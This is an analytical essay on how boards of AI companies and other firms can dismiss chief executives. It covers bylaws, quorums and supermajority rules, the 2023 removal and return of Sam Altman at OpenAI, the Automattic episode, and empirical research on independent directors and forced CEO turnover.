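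Secrecy carries more legal risk when the chief executive could have lawfully stopped the vote with advance warning. In *Adlerstein v. Wertheimer* (2002), directors secretly arranged a meeting where they issued new shares to end the chief executive's voting control and then dismissed him. The Court of Chancery set their actions aside because he could have used his votes to remove them first if he had known. *Klaassen* later made clear that such decisions are only voidable. Altman had no comparable power in 2023 because he held one of six board votes and could not have removed anyone alone.

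Under OpenAI's 2017 bylaws, any two directors could call a special meeting, so a chief executive could not prevent one by refusing to call it. The two directors had to give every director at least 48 hours' notice by telephone or electronic message. The notice had to state the date, time and place but did not have to state the purpose, so they could keep the reason for a meeting secret but could not hide the meeting itself.

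Brockman chaired the board in 2023 but did not know about the meeting to dismiss Altman, as Confino (2023) reported in Fortune. If the 2017 notice rule was still in force and the directors acted at a special meeting, Brockman could plausibly have argued that their decision was invalid, because Delaware's courts have been strict about notice of special meetings. Altman returned within days, so Brockman had little reason to sue.

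The board could act by written consent only if every director signed, which normally lets a chief executive who sits on the board block the action. But the same bylaws let directors, acting as members, decide by majority written consent without a meeting or prior notice. Four of the six could therefore have signed a document removing Altman and Brockman from the board. The remaining four would then have been the whole board and could have dismissed Altman as chief executive by unanimous written consent.

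### Recusal, empty seats and ties

Section 141 of the Delaware Code does not stop a chief executive from voting on his own dismissal. A company's own rules can require recusal, or a director may recuse himself voluntarily. The number of votes needed then depends on whether he leaves the meeting or stays and abstains. If six directors are present and the chief executive abstains, a motion still needs four votes. If he leaves, five remain and three votes are enough.

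Recusal by outside directors can protect a chief executive. Bret Taylor and D'Angelo both run companies that use OpenAI's models, so either might recuse himself from a vote on removing Altman. Suppose all nine of OpenAI Group's directors attended, removal required a majority of those present, and Altman voted against it. If Taylor and D'Angelo stayed but abstained, removal would need five votes from the other six directors. If they left, it would need only four of those six, because seven directors would be present. A conflict-of-interest policy that requires directors to abstain but not to leave can therefore make dismissal harder.

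Delaware has a separate rule for transactions in which a director has a personal interest, such as a severance agreement with a chief executive who sits on the board. Under section 144, such a transaction is generally protected from legal challenge if a majority of the disinterested directors approve it in good faith and with knowledge of the facts, even if they are too few to make a quorum. If most of the board has a conflict, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend it. The rule does not reduce the number of votes required to dismiss a chief executive.

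An empty seat can change a board's balance as much as a recusal can. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic had seven board seats before its stock-market listing in November 2026. Ordinary shareholders elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Holders of voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elected the other four.

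When all four of the Trust's seats were filled, its directors could form a quorum by themselves and win any ordinary vote 4–3. But Jay Kreps, one of the four, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in late October, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report. The six remaining directors could therefore split 3–3 between the Trust's directors and the others. Under Delaware's default rule, the quorum was still four, so the Trust's three directors could not form one without one of the others.

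Anthropic's charter gave the chief executive a tie-breaking vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. Dario Amodei would surely have had a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, so he should have lost the tie-breaking vote. But this would not have helped the directors who wanted to dismiss him, because a motion needs a majority and fails at 3–3.

The casting vote could have mattered more before any motion to remove the chief executive. For example, three directors might have wanted to delay a new model or pay outside lawyers to examine the company's safety practices. The chief executive could have said he had no personal conflict in either decision, then used his casting vote to pass a rival proposal, such as releasing the model on schedule. Directors who lost votes like these might never have gathered the evidence they needed to dismiss him.

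Earlier versions of the charter also required the approval of either the preferred stockholders' director or 61 per cent of all directors for certain matters listed in an unpublished agreement with investors. On a full board of seven, 61 per cent meant five votes, one more than the Trust's directors had. It is not publicly known whether the list included dismissing the chief executive. Anthropic had removed the provision from its charter by October 2026, although loops thinks the investors' agreement probably still gives the preferred stockholders' director some powers.

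It is unclear whether the chief executive's casting vote survived the listing. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus describes the voting rights of each class of shares but does not mention a casting vote. Anthropic also planned to give employees special shares that would act as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). According to 凤凰网, staff could vote on appointing one of the Trust's four directors, or removing one without cause, if the board's nominating committee objected to the Trust's decision. That vote would not settle a tie among the directors. Filling the empty board seat would do more to prevent ties, because seven directors can tie only if one is absent or abstains.

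### Why a larger board may find it easier

The size of a board and the number of firm opponents on it can matter more than how willing each of the other directors is to act. Suppose two directors on a board of six are certain to oppose a dismissal, as Altman and Brockman presumably were, and each of the other four will support it with probability 0.7. At a full meeting the motion needs four votes, so all four must agree. If they decide independently, the probability that the motion passes is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24.

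On a board of nine with one certain opponent, the motion needs five votes from the other eight directors. If each is as likely to agree as before, the probability that at least five do is about 0.81. The motion can pass even if three of the eight refuse, whereas on the smaller board all the remaining directors must agree.

But directors do not really decide independently. They read the same papers, hear the same explanations from management, and talk to one another before they vote. A director may also hold back until a majority looks certain, because a failed attempt leaves the chief executive in place and aware of who took part.

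Shared evidence narrows the gap between the two boards. Suppose the evidence is strong half the time and weak the other half, and each undecided director supports dismissal with probability 0.9 when it is strong and 0.5 when it is weak. The average is still 0.7, but the smaller board now dismisses the chief executive 36 per cent of the time and the larger one 68 per cent. If the undecided directors always vote alike, both boards do so 70 per cent of the time. The larger board's advantage therefore depends on its members forming separate judgements. Adding directors who all rely on the chief executive for information would do little to make dismissal more likely.

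### A two-thirds rule at OpenAI Group

OpenAI reportedly made it harder to dismiss its chief executive when it restructured. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) cites an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who was an expert witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Schizer found that bylaws from October 2025 require two-thirds of OpenAI Group's nonemployee directors to vote for dismissal. Before the restructuring, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough.

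The Group now has eight nonemployee directors. If the two-thirds rule covers all of them, six must vote for dismissal and three can block it. Shopifreaks, an e-commerce newsletter, said Altman needed two allies to block his dismissal in May 2026, when the board was smaller. He appears to have needed three, because with either six or seven nonemployee directors, two dissenters would still leave the required two-thirds.

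The two-thirds rule is less severe than it first appears, because it excludes the votes of the chief executive and any other employees. At a full meeting of nine, Altman's opponents would need five votes under an ordinary majority, and the two-thirds rule raises that to six. The rule might even have helped them on the 2023 board, which had only three nonemployee directors. If it had replaced the ordinary majority rather than adding to it, any two of D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could have dismissed Altman without Sutskever's vote.

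The case for a supermajority is that dismissing a chief executive is disruptive and hard to undo, so it should not depend on one person's vote. A wide margin may also persuade staff and investors that the decision is final, though the events of 2023 offer little support for this. The four votes against Altman made up two-thirds of the whole board and included every outside director, yet he returned within days.

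Critics see supermajority rules mainly as a way to entrench whoever is in charge. Shopifreaks cites a 2024 finding by ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, that the share of S&P 500 companies with such rules had fallen to just over one third. At listed companies, these rules mostly govern shareholder votes on matters such as mergers and bylaw changes, so the figure gives little indication of how many boards need a two-thirds vote to dismiss a chief executive.

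Suppose each of eight outside directors votes to dismiss a chief executive with probability 0.7 when dismissal is justified and 0.3 when it is not. If they decide independently, raising the requirement from five votes to six cuts the chance of a mistaken dismissal from about 6 per cent to 1 per cent, but it also cuts the chance of a justified dismissal from 81 per cent to 55 per cent.

Whether the higher threshold is better depends on how often it would prevent a mistaken dismissal, how often it would block a justified one, and how much harm each error does. A leading AI company that mistakenly dismissed its chief executive could lose many of its staff and a great deal of money. Directors who wrongly keep a chief executive can vote again later, though that may be too late to prevent the harm they feared. The case for the higher threshold is weakest when the chief executive influences who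 joins the board, because three loyal appointees would be enough to block removal.

The OpenAI Foundation's directors can get around the two-thirds threshold by removing and replacing the Group's directors. If the Foundation decides by ordinary majority, six of its eleven directors are enough at a full meeting. Suppose the Group's eight nonemployee directors split 4–4 over whether to remove Altman. The four in favor would be two votes short on the Group's board. On the Foundation's board, they would have six votes if Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who do not sit on the Group's board, joined them. Those six could then remove two of Altman's supporters from the Group's board, leaving four of the six remaining nonemployee directors in favor of removing him, which is exactly two-thirds.

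## The removal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023

Four directors, enough to carry the vote, dismissed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023. Nobody outside the board had the legal power to overrule them, but they agreed to reinstate him in less than five days. Much of the evidence about those days comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors and then OpenAI's chief scientist, testified under oath on 1 October 2025. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, posted on LessWrong, covers part of his testimony. Other directors and executives testified at the trial in spring 2026.

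The witnesses testified under oath, but they were recalling events from about two years earlier, and some had a strong interest in OpenAI's success. Sutskever, who left the company in 2024, put his remaining stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

### How the board came to split three and three

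At first OpenAI's only directors were its co-chairs, Altman and Musk. Loeber used tax filings and archived web pages to trace later changes in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. Holden Karnofsky joined the board after Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he founded, gave OpenAI $30 million in March 2017. Musk left in February 2018. Reid Hoffman and Adam D'Angelo joined within about two months, and Tasha McCauley was on the board by the end of that year.

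In 2021 Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, and Helen Toner joined the board. Karnofsky left that autumn because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic, a competitor. OpenAI's public records are inconsistent about when Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink, became a director. The company listed her as one in March 2019, but she does not appear in its tax filings until 2020.

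The departures of three outside directors cut the board from nine members to six in 2023. Hoffman's departure became public in March, although his LinkedIn profile dates it to January. Zilis resigned in March without giving a reason, and Hurd left in July to run for president.

| Date | Directors who worked for OpenAI | Outside directors |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | D'Angelo, Hoffman, Karnofsky, McCauley, Zilis |
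| End of 2022 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | D'Angelo, Hoffman, Hurd, McCauley, Toner, Zilis |
| Mid-July 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
| Evening of 17 November 2023 | Sutskever | D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
| After the settlement | None | D'Angelo, Summers, Taylor |

The board did not replace the three directors who had left. Loeber wondered whether the remaining directors had deadlocked, and a reader commented under the timeline that they had, citing The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. The comment is weak evidence, but a deadlock is plausible. The board had three insiders and three outsiders, so either group could block a candidate, and each had a reason to do so because the next director might give the other group a majority.

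Sutskever did not fit neatly into either group. He testified that he had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year, but would not call it planning because it had not been feasible. He was waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", and the departures of 2023 created that majority. He did not say which directors he had counted as friendly. If they included Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd, as well as Altman himself and Greg Brockman, the departures reduced the friendly directors from five of nine to two of six.

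Loeber thinks the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three directors who left had stayed. A seventh director might have persuaded one of the four not to dismiss Altman, or might have warned him. One extra vote for Altman would not have saved him by itself, since four votes are still a majority on a board of seven. Two extra votes would have, since four is not a majority of eight.

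The majority against Altman was also very new. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board and at one point supported the idea, but within weeks he voted with her to remove Altman.

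### The case the directors had

The outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo. He wrote them a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, using a form of email that disappears after it is read, because he expected that Altman would otherwise "find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

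Most or all of the screenshots in the Altman memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Some of the claims were third-hand. Sutskever wrote that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out of an earlier job for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he did not check it with Lightcap. In the memo he named several employees the directors might want to interview, but he did not recall discussing interviews with the directors. Asked why he had not spoken to the people involved himself, he said it had not occurred to him. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but that nothing he had learned had changed his view.

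Later testimony supports some of the memo's substance, despite the weaknesses in its method. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports Murati's recorded testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and "completely the opposite to another person". McCauley told the court that directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what he told them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). At least two people besides Sutskever have therefore made the central complaint under oath. But Murati was the memo's main source, so her testimony repeats its evidence and does not independently confirm it.

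### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday 17 November the four directors called a surprise meeting with Altman, without Brockman, and dismissed him as chief executive and as a director. Minutes later they met again and removed Brockman from the board. OpenAI (2023) announced the decision the same day, saying that the board had concluded, after "a deliberative review process", that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. The announcement gave no examples. The company named Murati interim chief executive and predicted "a seamless transition".

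The directors had expected Brockman to stay on as an employee. He quit that afternoon, as TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal* reports. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, at first publicly accepted the change. It told reporters that it "remains committed to Mira and their team", according to O'Brien (2023).

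Over the weekend the directors failed to win support inside the company. McCauley testified that she and her colleagues heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Senior executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that for him the answer that weekend was "definitely" no.

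The board also considered a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever recalled that the proposal, made on the Saturday or Sunday, was for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which company had approached the other first. The directors held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were interested but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive".

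Negotiations over Altman's return failed on Sunday, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. A former chief executive of GitHub had reportedly turned down the job, according to Search Engine Journal. At some point in these days, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad," Fortune (2026) reports from the trial.

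Late on Sunday night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research group. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified that within 24 hours of the dismissal Microsoft had done the legal work for a subsidiary that could employ them and much of OpenAI's staff. Microsoft estimated that hiring the team could cost nearly $25 billion, mostly to compensate them for the OpenAI shares they left behind. Spread over about 770 employees, that is about $32 million each.

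On Monday OpenAI's employees published an open letter to the board. About 500 of the 770 employees had signed when it appeared, and more than 700, or over 90 per cent, had signed by the end of the day. They called on the directors to reinstate Altman and Brockman, appoint two new lead independent directors and resign. The signatories said they might otherwise leave for the new Microsoft subsidiary, which they said had places for everyone. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions.

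Employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had been preparing to buy shares from them at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times OpenAI's value earlier in the year. The dismissal put that sale in doubt. Few employees could have expected the same price for shares in a company without its chief executive and most of its researchers.

The two sides settled late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, and Altman accepted an independent investigation. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat.

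According to California Insider, Altman said at the trial that the outgoing board had dismissed him, rehired him and appointed its own replacement. Only the board could replace its directors. After Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held three of the four remaining votes, so they could have stayed in office indefinitely.

### What investigators and a court decided

Taylor and Summers formed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors and OpenAI's executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their conclusions but not the report itself.

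According to the summary, the directors dismissed Altman because their relationship with him had broken down and they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or what it had told investors and customers. They believed that removing him would ease the company's management problems, and did not foresee that it would destabilise OpenAI. They acted on a compressed timetable, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

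That last finding does not show that the dismissal was unreasonable, since a decision can be reasonable without being mandatory. The board needed no cause to dismiss Altman, so the useful question was whether its loss of trust in him was reasonable. The summary does not settle whether he had misled the directors. It also separates safety from trust, which is hard to do because a board that cannot rely on what its chief executive tells it cannot judge whether the company's products are safe.

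The committee was not entirely detached either, since both members owed their seats to the settlement that had brought Altman back, and a harsh finding would have reopened the crisis they had joined the board to end. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but said he was too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. Altman rejoined the board on the day the summary came out.

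Musk's 2024 lawsuit, which accused Altman and OpenAI of breaking a commitment to remain a nonprofit, did not settle the matter either. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Musk wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, a reversal of the 2025 restructuring, and the removal of Altman and Brockman from their leadership roles. A court might therefore have removed Altman after the board's own attempt in 2023 had failed.

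On 18 May 2026 a nine-member jury found unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The jury's advisory verdict did not bind Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, but she agreed with it and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reports. The jurors considered only the time limit, not Musk's allegations, according to The Decoder. Musk announced an appeal. The judge suggested it would be difficult because the date by which he should have sued was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer, Fortune (2026) reports. No court has therefore decided whether Murati, McCauley and Toner described Altman's conduct accurately, or whether the board had good reason to dismiss him.

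### Was the board too small and inexperienced?

Three explanations for the reversal are common. The first is that a larger, more experienced board would have prevailed. Sutskever gave this some support when he called the process "rushed", which he attributed to the board's inexperience "in board matters". He was answering a lawyer for OpenAI whose questions invited that kind of answer, but he had been one of the four and had little to gain by criticising his own work. Nadella was harsher, telling the court that the episode was "amateur city", as Courthouse News reports.

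The four directors who removed the chief executive made several mistakes that an experienced director might have caught. They relied on a memo based mostly on one executive's account, apparently without interviewing the others it named. They then made that executive interim chief without making sure she would stand by the decision. They did not secure Microsoft's support in advance, although OpenAI ran on Microsoft's computers. They also seem to have had no plan for keeping the staff.

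The board's size explains less of what happened. Sutskever changed sides, but by then the other three directors had a secure majority on a board of four. The employees cannot have thought that the board had too few directors, either with six before the removal or with four after it, because they accepted a settlement that left three.

Inexperience also doesn't describe all four directors equally well. D'Angelo had been chief technology officer of Facebook and had run Quora for years. If his judgement had been the weak point, it would be odd for both sides to agree that he should stay. It seems fairer to say that the board as a group had never handled a crisis like this. That explains how the dismissal went wrong at the start. It is a less convincing explanation of why the directors gave up the following Tuesday, since by then they had presumably taken plenty of advice.

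### Did the directors fail to explain themselves?

The directors told the public that Altman had not been candid but never said about what. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from them even in private and wondered whether jealousy had played a part. Employees wrote in their letter that they had asked for specific facts and received no written evidence. Even Shear, whom the directors had just hired, reportedly threatened to leave unless the board documented its reasons.

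The directors had written evidence in a 52-page memo. They may have withheld it to protect Murati, who still worked at the company and whose screenshots made up much of it, or because they feared a lawsuit from Altman. The memo also contained claims that nobody had checked, including third-hand stories about how Altman and Brockman had left earlier jobs, and publishing it could easily have made things worse.

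Because the directors stayed silent, employees who had to decide on Sunday whom to believe had only their colleagues' account of a coup. Altman and Brockman were calling people they had worked with for years, while most of the staff did not know Toner or McCauley. Sutskever recalled seeing McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met.

Later events count against the idea that a better press release would have been enough. The memo's main accusations have been public since 2025, and in 2026 Murati, McCauley and Toner repeated their complaints in open court. If the missing explanation had been the main reason for the revolt, Altman should have lost a good deal of support after these disclosures. No comparable revolt followed, and he is still chief executive. This evidence is imperfect, because many current employees joined after 2023 and the company is worth several times as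 much, so they have even more to lose from a fight over its leadership. An explanation can also matter more before people have taken sides than years afterwards.

### Could any board have held?

The third explanation is that the board lost because the people who made OpenAI valuable could leave and take most of the value with them. Altman made a similar point in podcast remarks that came up at the trial. He acknowledged that the board had the legal ability to fire him but said that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure of its own kind.

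Microsoft's offer to hire Altman and OpenAI's staff weakened the directors' case for refusing to reinstate him. A walkout alone would have scattered OpenAI's researchers among many employers and perhaps slowed the whole field, which a safety-minded director might have accepted. The offer meant that most of them could move together to Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it. The nonprofit would have lost most of its staff, and Altman would have continued the same work at a company where neither OpenAI's directors nor any other nonprofit board had authority over him.

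Toner's testimony supports this reading. The offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, she told the court, according to California Insider. Of those who wanted to hold out, she is the best witness to the directors' reasoning, and what she says fits their conduct, because they appointed Shear on Sunday, before Nadella's announcement, and settled two days after it. But her account also lets her avoid saying that the board made a mistake, so it deserves a little caution.

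The employees' revolt probably grew the way a bank run does, because the more colleagues each person expected to leave, the more reason they had to leave too. A researcher who stayed while everyone else left would have been working at an empty company and holding worthless shares. Microsoft's job offer removed most of the risk of leaving, and Salesforce had also made OpenAI's researchers an offer. The pending share sale gave employees another reason to want the company restored to how it was before the removal.

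The evidence leaves open whether any board could have held out. Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, and the signatories wrote only that they might leave. Microsoft would have needed roughly $25 billion to take them on, and Nadella himself said that a mass departure would be very bad for both Microsoft and OpenAI, so he had good reasons to want a compromise. The directors gave way before it became clear how many of the 700 would actually leave.

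The second and third explanations also overlap. In a bank run, what people believe on the first day matters a great deal. If the directors had persuaded even a third of the staff by Saturday and kept Murati on their side, other employees would have had less reason to expect a mass departure, and fewer might have signed the letter. Microsoft had publicly backed Murati on Friday. A board with a checked dossier, a committed successor and an understanding with its main investor might have survived the weekend. OpenAI's directors had none of these, but it would have been hard to get them without Altman finding out, and they thought the attempt would fail if he did.

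### A founder with votes of his own

A dismissal can also fail for a simpler reason. On 9 September 2026, the board of Automattic, which owns WordPress.com and Tumblr, voted three to one to put the company's founder and chief executive, Matt Mullenweg, on paid leave. Mullenweg, the fourth director, cast the vote against. The board made Mark Davies, the chief financial officer, interim chief executive, according to *Automattic says Mullenweg is CEO again after three days* (Dina, 2026).

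Mullenweg was back in charge 33 hours later. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Inside the 33-hour failed boardroom coup to overthrow Wordpress founder Matt Mullenweg* that all three directors who had voted against him left, as did Davies and the chief legal officer. Nobody has publicly explained the vote or its reversal, and a person familiar with BlackRock's investment in Automattic could not understand how Mullenweg had regained control. The most likely explanation is his voting power. Mullenweg said in 2024 that he controlled 84 per cent of the company's votes, according to Dina (2026) in *Automattic names a new board after failed attempt to oust Mullenweg*. A shareholder with that many votes can normally replace directors at will. Mullenweg had named four new directors, including a science-fiction novelist, by the end of the month.

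The Automattic directors were experienced. One had been the company's founding chief executive, another was a retired general, and most had mentored Mullenweg for years. They did not explain themselves publicly either, but a good explanation would not have helped because 84 per cent of the votes were against them. Their case does not support the idea that experienced directors can make a dismissal last regardless of the governance structure.

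Altman had no such votes in 2023, and the comparison suggests that this made some difference. He returned only after more than four days, a threatened walkout by nearly the whole staff, and an offer from one of the world's richest companies. He also had to stay off the board for over three months, submit to an investigation, and work with a director who had voted to dismiss him. There is no sign that Mullenweg made any concessions.

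### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The order of events is one way to distinguish between the explanations. If many employees had committed to leaving before Microsoft made its offer, the offer explains less, and the directors' silence and Altman's popularity explain more. The published letter cannot show when they committed, because it came out after Nadella's announcement and relied on it. Drafts of the letter and employees' messages from the Saturday might show this. The directors' notes would also help if they record what the directors were ready to concede on Sunday and what they thought had changed by Tuesday.

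Researchers could also ask the signatories whether Sutskever's memo would have changed their minds at the time, though people are poor judges of what they would have done. Other companies are a better source of evidence, because OpenAI in 2023 had both an unprepared board and unusually mobile staff, and its case alone cannot show which was decisive. If the board's inexperience was decisive, well-advised boards should be able to make a dismissal last even when staff have attractive offers elsewhere. If the staff's ability to leave was decisive, dismissals should fail most often where employees can move together to a rival that can use their work immediately, however carefully the board has prepared.

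On the present evidence, the threat of a mass staff departure best explains why the directors reversed themselves, because they still had the votes and one of them has testified to what changed. Their poor preparation and silence better explain why the staff united against them so quickly. Better-chosen directors and a well-documented case would address the poor preparation. To guard against a mass departure, a board would need terms agreed long before any crisis, such as a promise from its main investor not to hire the staff as a group, or share awards that lose their value if employees leave together.

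## Whether independent directors dismiss chief executives

OpenAI's case alone cannot show whether independent directors generally treat chief executives differently than insiders do. Economists have studied this question since the 1980s at listed companies, which publish their financial results and the names of their directors. Most count forced turnovers, which are chief executives' departures that look like dismissals, and compare how often they follow poor results under different kinds of board.

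Companies rarely admit to firing a chief executive, so researchers have to infer it. Most follow a rule economist Robert Parrino devised in 1997. A departure counts as forced if the press reported that the chief executive was fired or left over a disagreement about policy. For chief executives under 60, it also counts as forced if the press gave no innocent reason, such as illness or another job, or if the company announced the departure less than six months ahead.

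Dismissals are rare by this rule. *Board Structure and Monitoring* (Guo and Masulis, 2019) reports 442 forced turnovers among 1,902 changes of chief executive at 1,231 American companies, a rate of about 2 per cent a year. *Interlocked Benchmarking* (Chen, Duchin and Fich, 2025) reports an annual rate of 2.5 per cent in a sample ending in 2019. At a constant 2.5 per cent a year, boards would dismiss about 22 per cent of chief executives within ten years if none left for other reasons.

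The rule probably misses dismissals that both sides agreed to describe as retirements. In a 2010 draft, Jenter and Lewellen avoided the problem by counting every departure and comparing the worst performers with the best. During their first five years in the job, chief executives in the bottom fifth for performance were 42 percentage points more likely to leave than those in the top fifth. At companies with high-quality boards, the gap was more than 70 points. These figures cover five years rather than one, but they suggest that boards push out many more chief executives than the press reports.

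Neither method measures whether a dismissal lasts. Comparing the names of OpenAI's chief executive at the start and end of 2023 would show no turnover, because the board dismissed Sam Altman in November and he returned within days.

### Outside directors and poor results

*Outside directors and CEO turnover* (Weisbach, 1988) began this line of research. Weisbach compared companies where outsiders held more than 60 per cent of board seats with companies where they held less than 40 per cent. Outsiders were directors who neither worked for the company nor had extensive dealings with it or its senior managers. According to Guo and Masulis, changes of chief executive were more closely linked to earlier poor performance at companies with outsider-dominated boards.

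Weisbach's measure, the sensitivity of turnover to performance, is how much more likely a chief executive is to leave when results are bad than when they are good. It measures oversight better than the number of dismissals does, because a board that fires chief executives at random has a sensitivity of zero, just like a board that never fires anyone.

The comparison does not show that outside directors caused the difference, because companies choose their boards and often change them in response to the company's or chief executive's performance. Graham, Kim and Leary, in *CEO-Board Dynamics*, followed American companies from 1920 to 2011. Boards became more independent when the chief executive changed and less independent the longer the new one stayed, especially after strong results. Board independence therefore results partly from turnover and performance.

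For example, a researcher who looked only at OpenAI's board as of December 2023 could wrongly conclude that a board made up entirely of outside directors had just dismissed the company's chief executive. Half the members of the board that dismissed him were insiders.

A third factor could also cause both board independence and dismissals. Guo and Masulis give the example of independent directors who care about their reputations and so prefer to join boards that already watch management closely. Such boards would have more independent members and dismiss more failing chief executives, even if adding an independent director to an ordinary board had no effect on dismissals.

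Reverse causation can also make good directors look useless. Suppose outside directors raise a company's profit margin by one percentage point, but companies add them only after their margins have fallen by three points. Companies with outside directors would then be two points behind the others, and a simple comparison would make the directors look harmful.

### Boards that had to change

The stock exchanges' 2003 rules let researchers avoid much of this problem. The rules required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and a nominating committee made up only of independent directors. Companies had to comply by 2004 or 2005, regardless of whether they were in trouble or what their chief executives wanted.

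Guo and Masulis classified companies by their board composition in 2001, before any of them could have reacted to the rules. A quarter lacked an independent majority. They measured how much the link between performance and dismissals changed at these companies, then subtracted the change at similar companies that already complied. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affected both groups equally, such as the greater public scrutiny of boards after the accounting scandals that prompted the rules.

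For the independent-majority rule, the estimated effect was −0.0556 for each 100 per cent of share-price performance relative to the market. The paper illustrates this with a company falling from the top quarter of performers, where shares beat the market by 23 per cent, to the bottom quarter, where they trailed it by 20 per cent. After the rule, this fall of 43 percentage points raised the yearly chance of dismissal by about 2.4 percentage points more than it had before (0.0556 × 0.43 ≈ 0.024). The paper repeats the calculation with operating profits in place of share prices, and for the rule on nominating committees.

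| Rule the company had to meet | Measure of performance | Rise in chance of dismissal after the fall, before the rule | Further rise once the rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of independent directors | Share price | 1.5 points | 2.4 points |
| Majority of independent directors | Operating profit | 0.4 points | 2.0 points |
| Fully independent nominating committee | Share price | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
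| Fully independent nominating committee | Operating profit | 0.65 points | 2.1 points |

These changes are small in absolute terms, but they more than double the earlier sensitivity in every case. Three other results make it more likely that the directors were responsible. Companies that had been furthest from an independent majority changed the most. Similar rules for audit and pay committees, which do not normally decide whether to replace a chief executive, had no significant effect. In a test using 5,000 imaginary reforms, chance alone seldom produced results as strong.

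The effect of independent directors is harder to separate from the effect of how companies choose them. Of the companies without an independent majority in 2001, 95 per cent also lacked an independent nominating committee, so most had to change both. Only 15 companies had an independent committee but not an independent board, too few to study separately. Among companies that already had an independent majority, switching to an independent nominating committee made dismissals more sensitive to share prices. Some of the effect that earlier researchers credited to outside directors may therefore come from who nominated them.

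The design largely removes the problem that troubled companies change their boards, because the exchanges set the timing. But the companies that had to change were smaller and more volatile on average, with more room to grow. They were matched with similar companies in the same industry, but only on characteristics that appear in the data. If the two groups would have diverged after 2003 anyway, the estimate would include that difference.

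*Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017), a summary of research on the same reforms, points out that the new definitions also let some companies meet the rule by reclassifying existing directors as independent, without changing who sat on the board. It calls clean evidence on the average effect of requiring independent boards "limited and contested". Companies that only changed the labels provide a useful comparison because they were subject to the same law over the same period but kept their existing directors.

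Chief executives could respond to the rules too. Kim and Lu found in *Unintended Consequences of the Independent Board Requirement on CEO Power* that those whose boards had to change filled more senior management posts with people they had hired, promoted or worked with before. Guo and Masulis's estimate already includes the effects of any such response, because it measures dismissals after everyone had adjusted. But a board that wants to replace a chief executive usually needs an internal candidate and colleagues who will speak honestly about the chief executive, and a loyal management team makes both harder to find.

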